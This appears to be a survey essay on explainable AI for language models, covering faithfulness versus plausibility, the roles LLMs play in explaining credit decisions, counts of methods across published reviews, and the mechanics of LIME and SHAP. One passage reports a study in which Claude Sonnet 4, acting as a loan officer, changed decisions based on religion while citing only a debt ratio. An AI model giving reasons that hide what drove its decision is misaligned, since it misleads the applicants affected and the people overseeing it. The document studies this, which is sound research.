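# How published studies explain large language models, and the roles the models play in explanation

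## What counts as an explanation, and what roles can a language model play in one?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers have tried LLMs on credit and hiring decisions and on medical questions, where the people affected may want to know why the model gave its answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds and tests methods for answering that question. LLMs are among the systems that need explaining, and they also write explanations of their own outputs and of other models' predictions.

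Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, define an explanation as extracting insight into how a system works and communicating it to the people concerned in terms they understand. Their example is SHAP, a method that splits a prediction into a positive or negative contribution from each input. Computing the SHAP values covers only the extraction. A chart of the values, with guidance on how to read it, completes the explanation. An LLM can do either part, but its performance on one is weak evidence of its performance on the other.

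### From tokens to an output

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Almost all current LLMs use a design called the transformer, whose central operation is self-attention. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for self-attention as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are three versions of the token vectors, which the layer computes with matrices of learned weights, and d is the length of the vectors in Q. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to each other token. Softmax turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each token's new vector is the weighted sum of the vectors in V.

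After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A one-page letter takes several hundred repetitions of this process.

A model that generates text processes each token using only the tokens before it. BERT, an earlier Google model, uses the tokens on both sides, which makes it suited to judging a finished text rather than writing a new one. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers turn BERT into a classifier by adding an output layer and continuing training on labelled examples. The classifier gives one probability per label, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Zhao and colleagues count BERT as an LLM, though models of its type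 have at most about a billion parameters and chat models usually have many more. Another survey, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), sorts explanation methods by this difference in how models use context.

A classifier gives a single number, and a researcher can ask which words raised or lowered it. But a generated answer is a long chain of token choices, each with its own probabilities, so the researcher first has to decide which part to explain. Several of the credit studies below avoid this problem by prompting the LLM for one probability.

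### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025), in *LLMs for Explainable AI*, illustrate this with a spam filter. A global explanation lists the words and patterns that raise the spam score across all emails, such as "free", "winner" or a run of exclamation marks. A local explanation identifies what affected one email's score, perhaps the phrase "claim your prize" and the number of links. A rejected loan applicant wants a local explanation, while the bank's managers, who need to know how the model treats applicants as a whole, are more likely to want a global one.

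A post hoc explanation comes from a separate step applied to a finished model, while an intrinsic explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction, as with a small decision tree whose rules anyone can read. An LLM's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, is harder to classify. Calderon and Reichart class it as intrinsic because the model generates it in the course of answering, but experiments are needed to determine whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that developers who call a model interpretable by design should have to test that claim just as they would test a post hoc explanation.

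A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It works even on a commercial model whose owner keeps its internals private, but it cannot describe those internals. Calderon and Reichart expect regulators to favour these methods because one set of test cases can work for many models.

### Faithful and convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that earlier work often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

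*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a language model gave a convincing but false reason for its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was given the role of loan officer and shown two versions of one application, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning for the rejection presented the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval presented the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither cited religion as a factor. The ratio was identical in both applications, so it cannot account for the different decisions.

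One flip could be chance, so the researchers ran 2,500 such pairs. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷). Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. The average effect is small, and the debt ratio may well have mattered too, but the stated reasons left out a factor that affected the decision, and reading them would not have revealed it.

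Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users spot the model's errors, although it has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also think that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

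Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can change with the task and the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The loan officer's reasoning fails this test because an observer who had read that the debt ratio was insurmountable would have wrongly predicted a second rejection.

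### One loan refusal, three roles

A case study in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) supplies an applicant to work with. A lender's model has refused this person a loan, and SHAP gives these contributions:

| Feature | Value | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 580 | −0.35 |
| Annual income | $28,000 | −0.25 |
| Existing debt | $10,000 | −0.15 |
| Employment length | not stated | +0.10 |

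Negative scores count against the applicant. What an LLM has to do with the refusal depends on where the lender uses it.

**Subject.** Suppose first that the lender gave the application to an LLM, and the LLM refused it. The LLM is then the subject, the thing whose behaviour needs explaining. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, with records from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. Their prompt listed the borrower's details and asked for the probability of full repayment, with a brief explanation. They then computed SHAP scores for three small open models by running each one repeatedly on altered applications. In this arrangement, the scores in the table would describe the LLM.

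**Explainer.** Suppose instead that the refusal came from a conventional credit model, such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. An employee gives the application and the refusal to an LLM and asks for the reasons. The LLM is now the explainer, because it supplies reasons for a decision that another system made. The quality of those reasons depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. *In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this role, showed GPT-4 sixteen slightly altered versions of a case, each with the other model's output, and asked it to rank the features that drove the result. These examples give the LLM evidence of how the other model behaves. If the employee supplies only the one application, the LLM can rely only on general knowledge of lending, such as that low credit scores usually hurt, which may not be true of this particular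 model.

**Translator.** Suppose the lender has already run SHAP on the credit model and wants a letter for the applicant. The LLM turns the SHAP table into prose: "The main reason was your credit score of 580. Your income of $28,000 and your existing debt of $10,000 also counted against you, while your length of employment counted in your favour." In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) describe this use as a growing trend in XAI, and object that smoother prose can make people rely on a system more without understanding it better.

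Even this modest job needs care with the inputs. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses the opposite sign convention from the table above, with positive scores pushing towards the adverse outcome. An LLM that confused the two conventions would reverse every reason in the letter. The same prompt also gives the LLM the applicant's protected attributes, which might be sex or ethnicity, although the credit model never used them.

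### Where the roles overlap

A self-explanation is an LLM's account of its own output, so the LLM is both the explainer and the thing explained. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues asked for a brief self-explanation with each repayment probability, and treated it as an unverified claim to check against the SHAP scores. These explanations are local, because each covers one prediction. In a companion study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) named a feature without describing an applicant and asked whether its effect would be positive, negative or neutral, which is closer to a global self-explanation. The answers of four small models agreed with their SHAP trends between 25% and 57% of the time on average, with chance at about 33%. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that LLMs are good at producing reasons that seem logical to people, and that demand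 for user-friendly products rewards this skill whether or not the reasons are faithful.

The roles of explainer and translator can also overlap. In one method that Kroeger and colleagues tested, the prompt contained other cases with explanations from a method such as SHAP, and the LLM had to explain a new case in the same style. It had no scores for the new case to translate, but it was imitating another method more than studying the model being explained.

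A translator can start explaining without anyone intending it. In the case study behind the table, the system's reply to the applicant adds that if income rose to around $50,000, its contribution might move closer to zero or above. The SHAP table gives the contribution of an income of $28,000 but not of any other income. The added sentence is therefore a prediction about the credit model, and the only way to check it is to run the model again with the higher income.

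LLMs also write and check altered inputs for tests in this research, but neither job amounts to explaining a decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) used an auxiliary LLM to change one concept in a question while keeping the rest realistic, to see whether the answer changed. Arcuschin and colleagues used an LLM to write the paired loan applications, with mixed quality. A second LLM checked whether the edits changed more than they should, and that check removed 42% of the candidate concepts.

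The other role of an LLM is to grade explanations. Explingo, a system that Suh and colleagues discuss, uses one LLM to write narratives from SHAP scores and another to grade them. Such grades may not measure faithfulness. *XAI-Arena* (2026) compared LLM ratings of faithfulness with a test that removes the highest-scored inputs first and tracks the model's prediction, and found a correlation of only −0.127. The ratings correlated much more strongly with the stability of the explanations, though partly because SHAP had both higher ratings and higher stability than LIME, another attribution method.

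### A different standard for each role

When an LLM is the explainer, its account is correct if it matches the behaviour of the model that made the decision, whether that is a separate credit model or the LLM itself. Kroeger and colleagues tested this fairly directly for neural networks by altering the features the LLM had named and measuring how much the prediction changed. When an LLM is the translator, its text is correct if it matches the output of the other method. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a system that checks this routinely. An LLM extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative, and the system compares them with the SHAP table. For the applicant above, a letter that put income before credit score would contain a rank error, one that counted employment length against the applicant would contain a sign error, and one that gave the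 credit score as 620 would contain a value error.

Results under one standard do not carry over to the other. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested both roles on the same LendingClub data with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models were given the correct ranking of features and told to return it as a list, they made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, changing "two years" to "two months" in the description of a feature. When the prompt included neither the ranking nor worked examples, the models' top four features for XGBoost matched on average between 10% and 23% of SHAP's top four, compared with about 17% for four features drawn at random from the 24.

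The near-perfect score is an upper bound on how well the language model translates, because copying a list is easier than writing a letter. The low score measures disagreement with SHAP, which is itself only one description of how XGBoost behaves. This limitation matters more when the language model acts as translator, because its letter is checked only against the SHAP table. A letter with every rank, sign and value in place passes even if the SHAP scores misdescribe the credit model, in which case it gives the applicant the wrong reasons.

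## Which explanation methods do published studies use most?

Published counts disagree about which explanation method is most common, so SHAP's frequent use in the examples so far does not make it the usual way to explain a language model. *Exploring the Intersection of Large Language Models (LLMs) and Explainable AI (XAI)* (Sebin, Taskin and Mehdiyev, 2024) reports mainly SHAP and LIME. *The Explainability of Transformers* (Fantozzi and Naldi, 2024) found that researchers relied most on attention, the relevance weights that a transformer computes between tokens. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common topic at three large machine-learning conferences is concept-based explanation, which describes a model in terms of ideas a person would recognise. Calderon and Reichart, who have the largest count, found that recent papers using an LLM most often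 explain in written language.

Two other reviews are narrower. *XAI meets LLMs* (Cambria, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) covers only frequently cited papers, and *A systematic review of explainable AI methods for transformers in software engineering* (University of Stuttgart, 2024) covers models for tasks such as writing and debugging code.

| Count | Where it searched | Papers | Leading method |
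|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and Reichart | Semantic Scholar, 2015 to mid-2024 | 14,676, cut to 2,009 | Attribution overall, written explanations where the paper employs an LLM |
| Sebin and colleagues | Web of Science, Scopus, IEEE Xplore and a preprint server | 96, cut to 21 | SHAP and LIME |
| Fantozzi and Naldi | Scopus, to February 2024 | 279, cut to 95 | Attention |
| Cambria and colleagues | Leading AI journals, and preprints to October 2023 | 1,030, cut to 233, then 35 | No ranking by method |
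| *A systematic review of explainable AI methods for transformers in software engineering* | IEEE Xplore, ACM Digital Library, Google Scholar | 32 kept | No ranking by use, but SHAP had the most empirical support |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–24 | 617 kept | Concept-based explanation |

Calderon and Reichart provide the best evidence for LLMs in particular, because they count papers that use an LLM separately and cover far more papers than the other counts. Among the LLM papers, written explanations are the most common method, followed by feature attribution, with LIME and SHAP far behind.

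### Papers that employ an LLM

Calderon and Reichart searched for papers using a long list of phrases such as "LLM interpretability" and "black box NLP" (natural language processing). They kept papers whose title or abstract had at least one keyword for language technology and one for explanation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then read the 14,676 titles and abstracts, discarded the irrelevant papers and labelled the rest by field and method. It gave three answers for each paper, and the majority answer counted. To check the labels, one of the researchers labelled 100 papers by hand and agreed with Gemini about the method in 92% of cases.

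Of the 2,009 remaining papers, 1,495 came from NLP and computer science, and 514 from other fields, such as medicine and economics. Feature attribution led in both groups over the whole decade, with 32.8% in NLP and 39.0% elsewhere. The papers of 2023–24 that employ an LLM have a different distribution:

| Method (% of 2023–24 papers) | NLP, no LLM | NLP, with LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, with LLM |
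|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language explanations | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |
| Attribution, except LIME and SHAP | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Probing | 11.4 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Self-explaining models | 7.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Clustering | 3.4 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 2.6 |

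Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal components. Probing trains a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to find what information they contain. Clustering puts similar texts together, often by using these vectors. The table omits three smaller categories: adversarial attacks, diagnostic test sets and classic models such as decision trees.

The percentages correspond to about 396 LLM papers in NLP and 115 in other fields. Outside NLP, the 48.7% is about 56 papers, while the 2.6% for mechanistic interpretability is only three. Language explanations would still lead if some papers were mislabelled, but the order of the small categories could change.

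Calderon and Reichart's years run from June to June, so "2023–24" means mid-2022 to mid-2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of explanation papers that used an LLM rose from 2.5% to 66.7% in NLP and from zero to 50.7% in other fields. The LLM columns therefore describe the first wave of this work.

Language explanations are a broad category, which in the instructions to Gemini included chains of thought and rationales. Rationales can be either new text or passages picked out of the input. The category covers studies that ask a chatbot to reason step by step and present the reasoning as its explanation, as well as studies that train a model to write reasons. Calderon and Reichart think language explanations are popular outside NLP because they require only a prompt, not code or access to the model's internals. They also call the rapid adoption of these explanations concerning, since researchers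 still dispute whether they are faithful.

Methods that use techniques for establishing cause and effect were rare, appearing in 5.2% of the NLP papers and 1.9% of the others over the decade, though Calderon and Reichart consider them important for faithfulness.

### Subject, explainer or merely present

A paper can use an LLM without explaining one. Calderon and Reichart first asked Gemini whether each paper used an LLM, but Gemini often counted BERT as one, so they searched the abstracts for words such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Llama" instead. A keyword shows that an LLM is in the paper, but not what role it plays. A paper in which ChatGPT turns a credit model's SHAP scores into a letter therefore goes in the same column as one that uses SHAP to explain ChatGPT.

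Each paper also has only one method label, so the study with the letter could count under either SHAP or language explanations, depending on what its abstract emphasises. The 4.3% for LIME and SHAP is therefore not the share of studies that used those methods to explain an LLM, and some of the 48.7% must concern other models' decisions. Finding out how many studies fall under each of the three roles would require going back to the papers.

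Sebin and colleagues asked separately which XAI methods researchers use to understand LLMs and how researchers use LLMs to explain. They report that researchers mostly used SHAP and LIME, often together. They also report that models like ChatGPT were good at explaining the output of XAI methods, which is the translator's role, and that there was a gap in using LLMs directly as explainers. The paper describes research in progress, and its abstract gives no paper counts for the methods or roles.

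These two findings may be connected. SHAP and LIME produce a short list of scores that fits easily in a translator's prompt. If many of the 21 papers used an LLM as a translator, SHAP and LIME would be the most common methods even if they seldom explained an LLM. Sebin and colleagues describe the methods as ways to understand "AI decision-making", which could mean the LLM's decisions or another model's.

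The gap Sebin and colleagues report also seems surprising given Calderon and Reichart's 48.7%. The most likely reason is that the two papers selected studies differently. Sebin and colleagues kept studies that combine LLMs and XAI, but the term XAI may never appear in a medical study where a chatbot gives reasons for its diagnosis. Calderon and Reichart's keywords included ordinary words such as "explanation" and "understanding", which would match many more such studies.

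A keyword search can greatly overcount relevant studies, as it did for research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models* (2025) searched the full text of computing papers from November 2022 to November 2024 for terms covering recommendation, LLMs and explanation. Of the 232 papers found, only six used an LLM to explain recommendations. Most of the others mentioned all three subjects without combining them in this way.

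Even those six papers differ in what the LLM does. In two, the LLM explains recommendations that it made itself. In another, a separate system ranks the items without a black-box model, and GPT-2 writes an explanation from the item's features and the user's estimated preferences. A fourth uses an LLM to explain the topics in a student's search profile, which helps the student adjust the profile but does not show how the system ranks its results. The review calls such texts justifications because they tend to give reasons a recommendation makes sense to the user instead of analysing the algorithm.

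Medical reviews have the same problem with the word "interpretability". *Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care* lists 12 studies on explainability and five on the LLM's inner reasoning. The explainability studies either add information such as references or ask the LLM to explain itself. One of the five studies on inner reasoning assesses the reasoning behind ChatGPT's responses to 119 public health examination questions, and another uses GPT-3 to group patients with similar prescriptions. Neither would count as mechanistic interpretability in Calderon and Reichart's scheme.

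### Whether BERT counts

Sebin and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, name BERT as an example of an LLM, and *Towards Transparent AI* also includes models of BERT's type. Calderon and Reichart exclude such models from their LLM columns unless the abstract also mentions a newer model. The difference matters because attribution methods were designed for classifiers such as BERT, and researchers can download BERT and inspect its gradients and attention weights.

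The result depends strongly on the definition of an LLM. Attribution, including LIME and SHAP, accounts for 43.7% of the papers without LLMs in NLP and 59.4% in other fields, compared with 22.7% and 28.6% of the papers with LLMs. If every model in the "other fields" columns counted as an LLM, attribution would have about 47% of the papers and language explanations about 24%, which reverses the order. That is an extreme case, since some of those papers use topic models or other techniques that nobody calls an LLM, but counting BERT as an LLM would move the result in the same direction.

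Fantozzi and Naldi cover a still wider range of models. They searched Scopus for "explainability AND transformers", read the results and kept only papers that propose or apply explanation methods to a transformer. Many of these transformers do tasks unrelated to language, such as detecting COVID-19 in X-rays, predicting deaths after a stroke, forecasting water temperature or detecting distracted drivers. Image applications were about as common as text applications. Attention-based methods were the most common, either alone or combined with methods that use gradients or activations (the values the network computes internally). A transformer computes attention weights for every prediction, so they are convenient for a researcher adding an explanation to a new medical or driving model. Users of ChatGPT cannot see its attention weights, and this count gives little idea of how researchers explain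 such a model.

The Stuttgart review is also about transformers, but in only one field. It sorts the methods in its 32 studies into attention-based, gradient-based and model-agnostic, and names SHAP as the method with the most empirical support. This only weakly supports the ranking by Sebin and colleagues, because the method with the most empirical support isn't necessarily the most common.

General reviews of XAI are even less informative about LLMs. For instance, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reviews 70 studies from 2017 to 2025. Only seven used transformers, while 28 used convolutional networks, which mostly analyse images.

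### Search words and categories

Moshkovitz and colleagues started with conference papers whose abstracts contained "explainability", "interpretability", "explainable" or "interpretable". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer Google model, classified 617 of them as mainly about explaining machine-learning models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%, a much smaller check than Calderon and Reichart's.

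Of the papers, 31% were mainly about concept-based explanation, 19% about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% about feature attribution or saliency maps. Only 2% were mainly about data attribution, which traces an output back to training examples. The papers cover all of machine learning. Computer vision applications appeared in 46% of them and language applications in 26%.

None of the 20 questions covered counterfactuals or written explanations, Calderon and Reichart's leading category, so neither could have appeared in the results. The high rank of concept-based explanation also depends on how sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into features a person may be able to name, are classified. Moshkovitz and colleagues count them as concept-based, while Calderon and Reichart put them under mechanistic interpretability. A paper on sparse autoencoders could have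 only one label in Calderon and Reichart's survey, but it could count towards both topics in the conference survey, where each question had its own answer. The 31% and the 19% therefore overlap, and adding them would overstate the share of work on model internals.

The choice of search phrase can change a count severalfold. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. A Web of Science search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found 1,963 publications for 2024 alone. Mechanistic interpretability looks much rarer in these counts than among the 617 conference papers, where a 19% share would be more than a hundred papers from three conferences over about two years. Gemini classified each conference paper by topic, whereas the Scopus search required the exact phrase, which became common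 for neural networks only recently. The two databases may also differ in how well they cover conferences.

### Choosing papers by citations

Cambria and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI journals and 548,711 computer science preprints. They looked for words about explanation, including "interpret", "fairness" and "causal inference", and for model names, including "bert" and "falcon". They found 1,030 papers. Words like "explain" turn up in papers on any subject, so they read the titles and abstracts by hand and kept 233. They could not cover all of these, so they chose 35, mainly by average citations per year.

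They class 17 of the 35 as papers "to explain", meaning papers that try to show how LLMs work. The rest either use an LLM's explanations to improve another task, or discuss problems and benchmarks. Their overview table gives each paper's target and goal but does not group the papers by method. A grouping based on their descriptions looks like this:

| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Finds internal components or causal structure behind a behaviour | 3 |
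| Uses a knowledge graph (a network of facts) with a language model, or extracts one from it | 3 |
| Tests or improves the reasoning an LLM writes | 3 |
| Scores the input or applies saliency maps | 2 |
| Uses an LLM to describe image categories or explain recommendations | 2 |
| Displays attention weights | 1 |
| Generates counterfactual texts | 1 |
| Describes a text-processing module in ordinary language | 1 |
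| Adds a module for logical reasoning to a language model | 1 |

No method dominates the 17 papers, and no paper is mainly about LIME or SHAP. Some hardly explain an LLM. In one, GPT-3 writes descriptions of visual categories, and a separate system uses them to classify photographs. Cambria and colleagues say that in most of the work they reviewed, interpretability is a by-product of trying to improve performance on a task.

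The citation filter probably explains much of the absence of LIME and SHAP. Calderon and Reichart report that in NLP, mechanistic papers averaged 27.3 citations, attribution papers 20.6 and language explanation papers 13.2, but papers using LIME or SHAP averaged only 7.4. Researchers have more reason to cite a paper that introduces a new tool than one that applies an existing tool to new records. Selecting papers by citations is a reasonable way to find influential work, but it removes much of the routine use that a count of common methods should include.

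### Differences between fields

In Calderon and Reichart's data, NLP and other fields differ most in how often they study model internals. They counted 167 mechanistic papers from the decade in NLP (11.2%) and nine in all other fields combined (1.8%). LIME and SHAP were more common outside NLP (9.6%) than within it (4.3%).

Part of the reason is that researchers in different fields have different questions. In healthcare, including psychology, 66.5% of papers used local explanations, which suit patients and therapists who need to understand one decision. In neuroscience, 75% used global ones. Neuroscientists often compare a language model's internal vectors with recordings of brain activity to learn about the brain rather than the model. Calderon and Reichart count this as probing, which makes up 64% of the papers in that field.

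Calderon and Reichart also think that many researchers outside NLP choose a method because it is familiar and has convenient software. LIME and SHAP have well-known code packages, and clustering comes with standard data science tools. Calderon and Reichart's counts cannot show why researchers chose a method, but a small survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports the idea. About half of the respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation. If convenience is the main reason, that would help explain the move to written explanations outside NLP, because prompting a chatbot is simpler than running SHAP.

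Some of the differences between fields may come from the labelling. When Gemini could not classify an explanation as local or global from the abstract, Calderon and Reichart used the usual label for its method, which was local for attribution and language explanations and global for probing and mechanistic interpretability. The contrast between healthcare and neuroscience therefore partly reflects the different methods the two fields use.

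### Counts for 2025 and 2026

More recent counts cover narrower groups of papers. The most useful one for LLMs is in the appendix to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who asked the same questions about papers from two leading 2025 conferences, ACL in NLP and CVPR in computer vision.

| Main topic (% of explanation papers) | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | ACL 2025 | CVPR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanation | 31 | 25.0 | 42.3 |
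| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
| Feature attribution or saliency maps | 18 | 8.9 | 23.1 |

The researchers identified 108 papers on explanation among the 1,978 accepted at ACL. Mechanistic interpretability was about three times as common there as attribution. Among the NLP papers with LLMs that Calderon and Reichart counted from mid-2022 to mid-2024, attribution was still slightly more common than mechanistic interpretability (19.4% against 15.2%). The difference is consistent with a real shift towards studying model internals, but the two counts define their categories differently, and the ACL count covers only one NLP conference.

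Comparisons within one conference avoid the problem of definitions. At ICLR, the share of explanation papers that were about mechanistic interpretability rose from 19.6% in 2024 to 30.1% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 17.7% to 23.4% at NeurIPS and from 7.9% to 17.3% at ICML. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers on the topic across three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase, and suggests the number could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

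*Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed medical systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction, mostly by having several LLM-based agents work together. Of the 1,102 records found in four databases in November 2025, 72 papers were read in full and nine were included. All nine systems explained themselves in text, usually by recording their reasoning steps or what each agent contributed. Most also cited retrieved evidence such as clinical guidelines. Few gave importance scores for input features.

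The review covers only nine papers, and its selection rules favoured this result. A system had to reason in explicit steps to qualify as agentic, and the reviewers accepted those steps as an explanation. Of the 63 papers they excluded after full reading, 17 had no explanation features or described them unclearly. None of the nine studies reported prospective use with patients, so the review shows what developers build into experimental systems, not whether clinicians would choose the same kind of explanation.

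## How do LIME and SHAP explain a language model's output?

LIME and SHAP score each part of an input by running the model many times on altered versions of that input and measuring how its output changes. Researchers call this perturbation-based attribution. It is applied after the model is trained (post hoc) and explains one output at a time (local), and its basic form works with any model (model-agnostic). Few of the LLM papers that Calderon and Reichart counted used LIME or SHAP itself, but many newer methods for scoring the parts of a prompt are variants of them.

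LIME and SHAP were designed for models that output a number. An LLM outputs text, so researchers also have to decide what to score. They have to limit how many alterations of the prompt they test, too, because a prompt can run to thousands of tokens.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but a simple model can often imitate it on inputs close to the one of interest. For a text, LIME works as follows:

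1. Make altered copies of the text by deleting words at random. Record each copy as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every word still present.
2. Run the model on each copy and note its score, such as the probability of "positive".
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher for copies closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the ones and zeros. Each word's coefficient is its attribution score.

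In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model being explained, z is an altered copy of the text, and z′ is that copy's list of ones and zeros. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complicated explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most K words with non-zero coefficients. They picked those words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fitted the coefficients by least squares.

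One of their examples was a classifier, much simpler than an LLM, that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

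LIME deletes words at random, so a second run can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook the uncertainty that sampling introduces. The linear model may also fit badly, even close to the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation.

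### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a text, researchers treat the words as players and the model's score as the winnings. If v(S) is the score when only the words in the set S are present, and the text has n words, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

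The sum covers every set S of words that does not contain the word i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders of adding the words in which exactly the words in S come before i. The second is the change in the score from adding i to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding the word, over all those orders.

Shapley values sum to the difference between the score for the full text and the score for the empty one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that combine it with two other conditions: a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's usual weights are chosen by judgement, and a regression that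 uses them generally violates at least one of these conditions.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's method for applying Shapley values to a model's predictions. Most models cannot accept an input with gaps, so SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. With text, however, researchers usually delete the words outside S or replace them with a placeholder.

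An exact calculation needs the score for all 2ⁿ subsets of the words. One way to estimate the values is to draw random orders, add the words one at a time and average the changes. Another is Kernel SHAP, which uses LIME's regression but weights a subset of s words by

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten words, a subset of one word or nine words has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains the reason: one part's effect is easiest to see when almost everything else is absent or almost everything else is present. For the empty and the full text the weight is infinite, which forces the regression to match both scores exactly. LIME gives little weight to a nearly empty text because it is so far from the original.

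### "Not bad" under both methods

Suppose that a model gives these probabilities that a text is positive:

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 |

Two words have only two orders. Adding "not" to the empty text changes the probability by −0.1, and adding it after "bad" changes it by +0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.25. Adding "bad" changes the probability by −0.4 when it comes first and by +0.3 when it follows "not", so its Shapley value is −0.05. The two values sum to 0.2, the difference between the probability for the full text (0.7) and for the empty text (0.5).

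A linear fit that weights all four texts equally has the same two coefficients, but its starting value is 0.325 instead of 0.5. It therefore predicts 0.525 for the full phrase, while the model's probability is 0.7.

LIME would give more weight to the texts closest to "not bad". If each deletion halves the weight, the full phrase has a weight of 4, the single words 2 each and the empty text 1. The coefficients become about +0.37 for "not" and +0.07 for "bad", so "bad" now counts in favour of a positive label. Neither sign is a mistake, because the two methods weight the effects of "bad" differently. LIME emphasises changes to the full phrase, where deleting "bad" lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.4. The Shapley value gives equal importance to the effect of adding "bad" to an empty text, which lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

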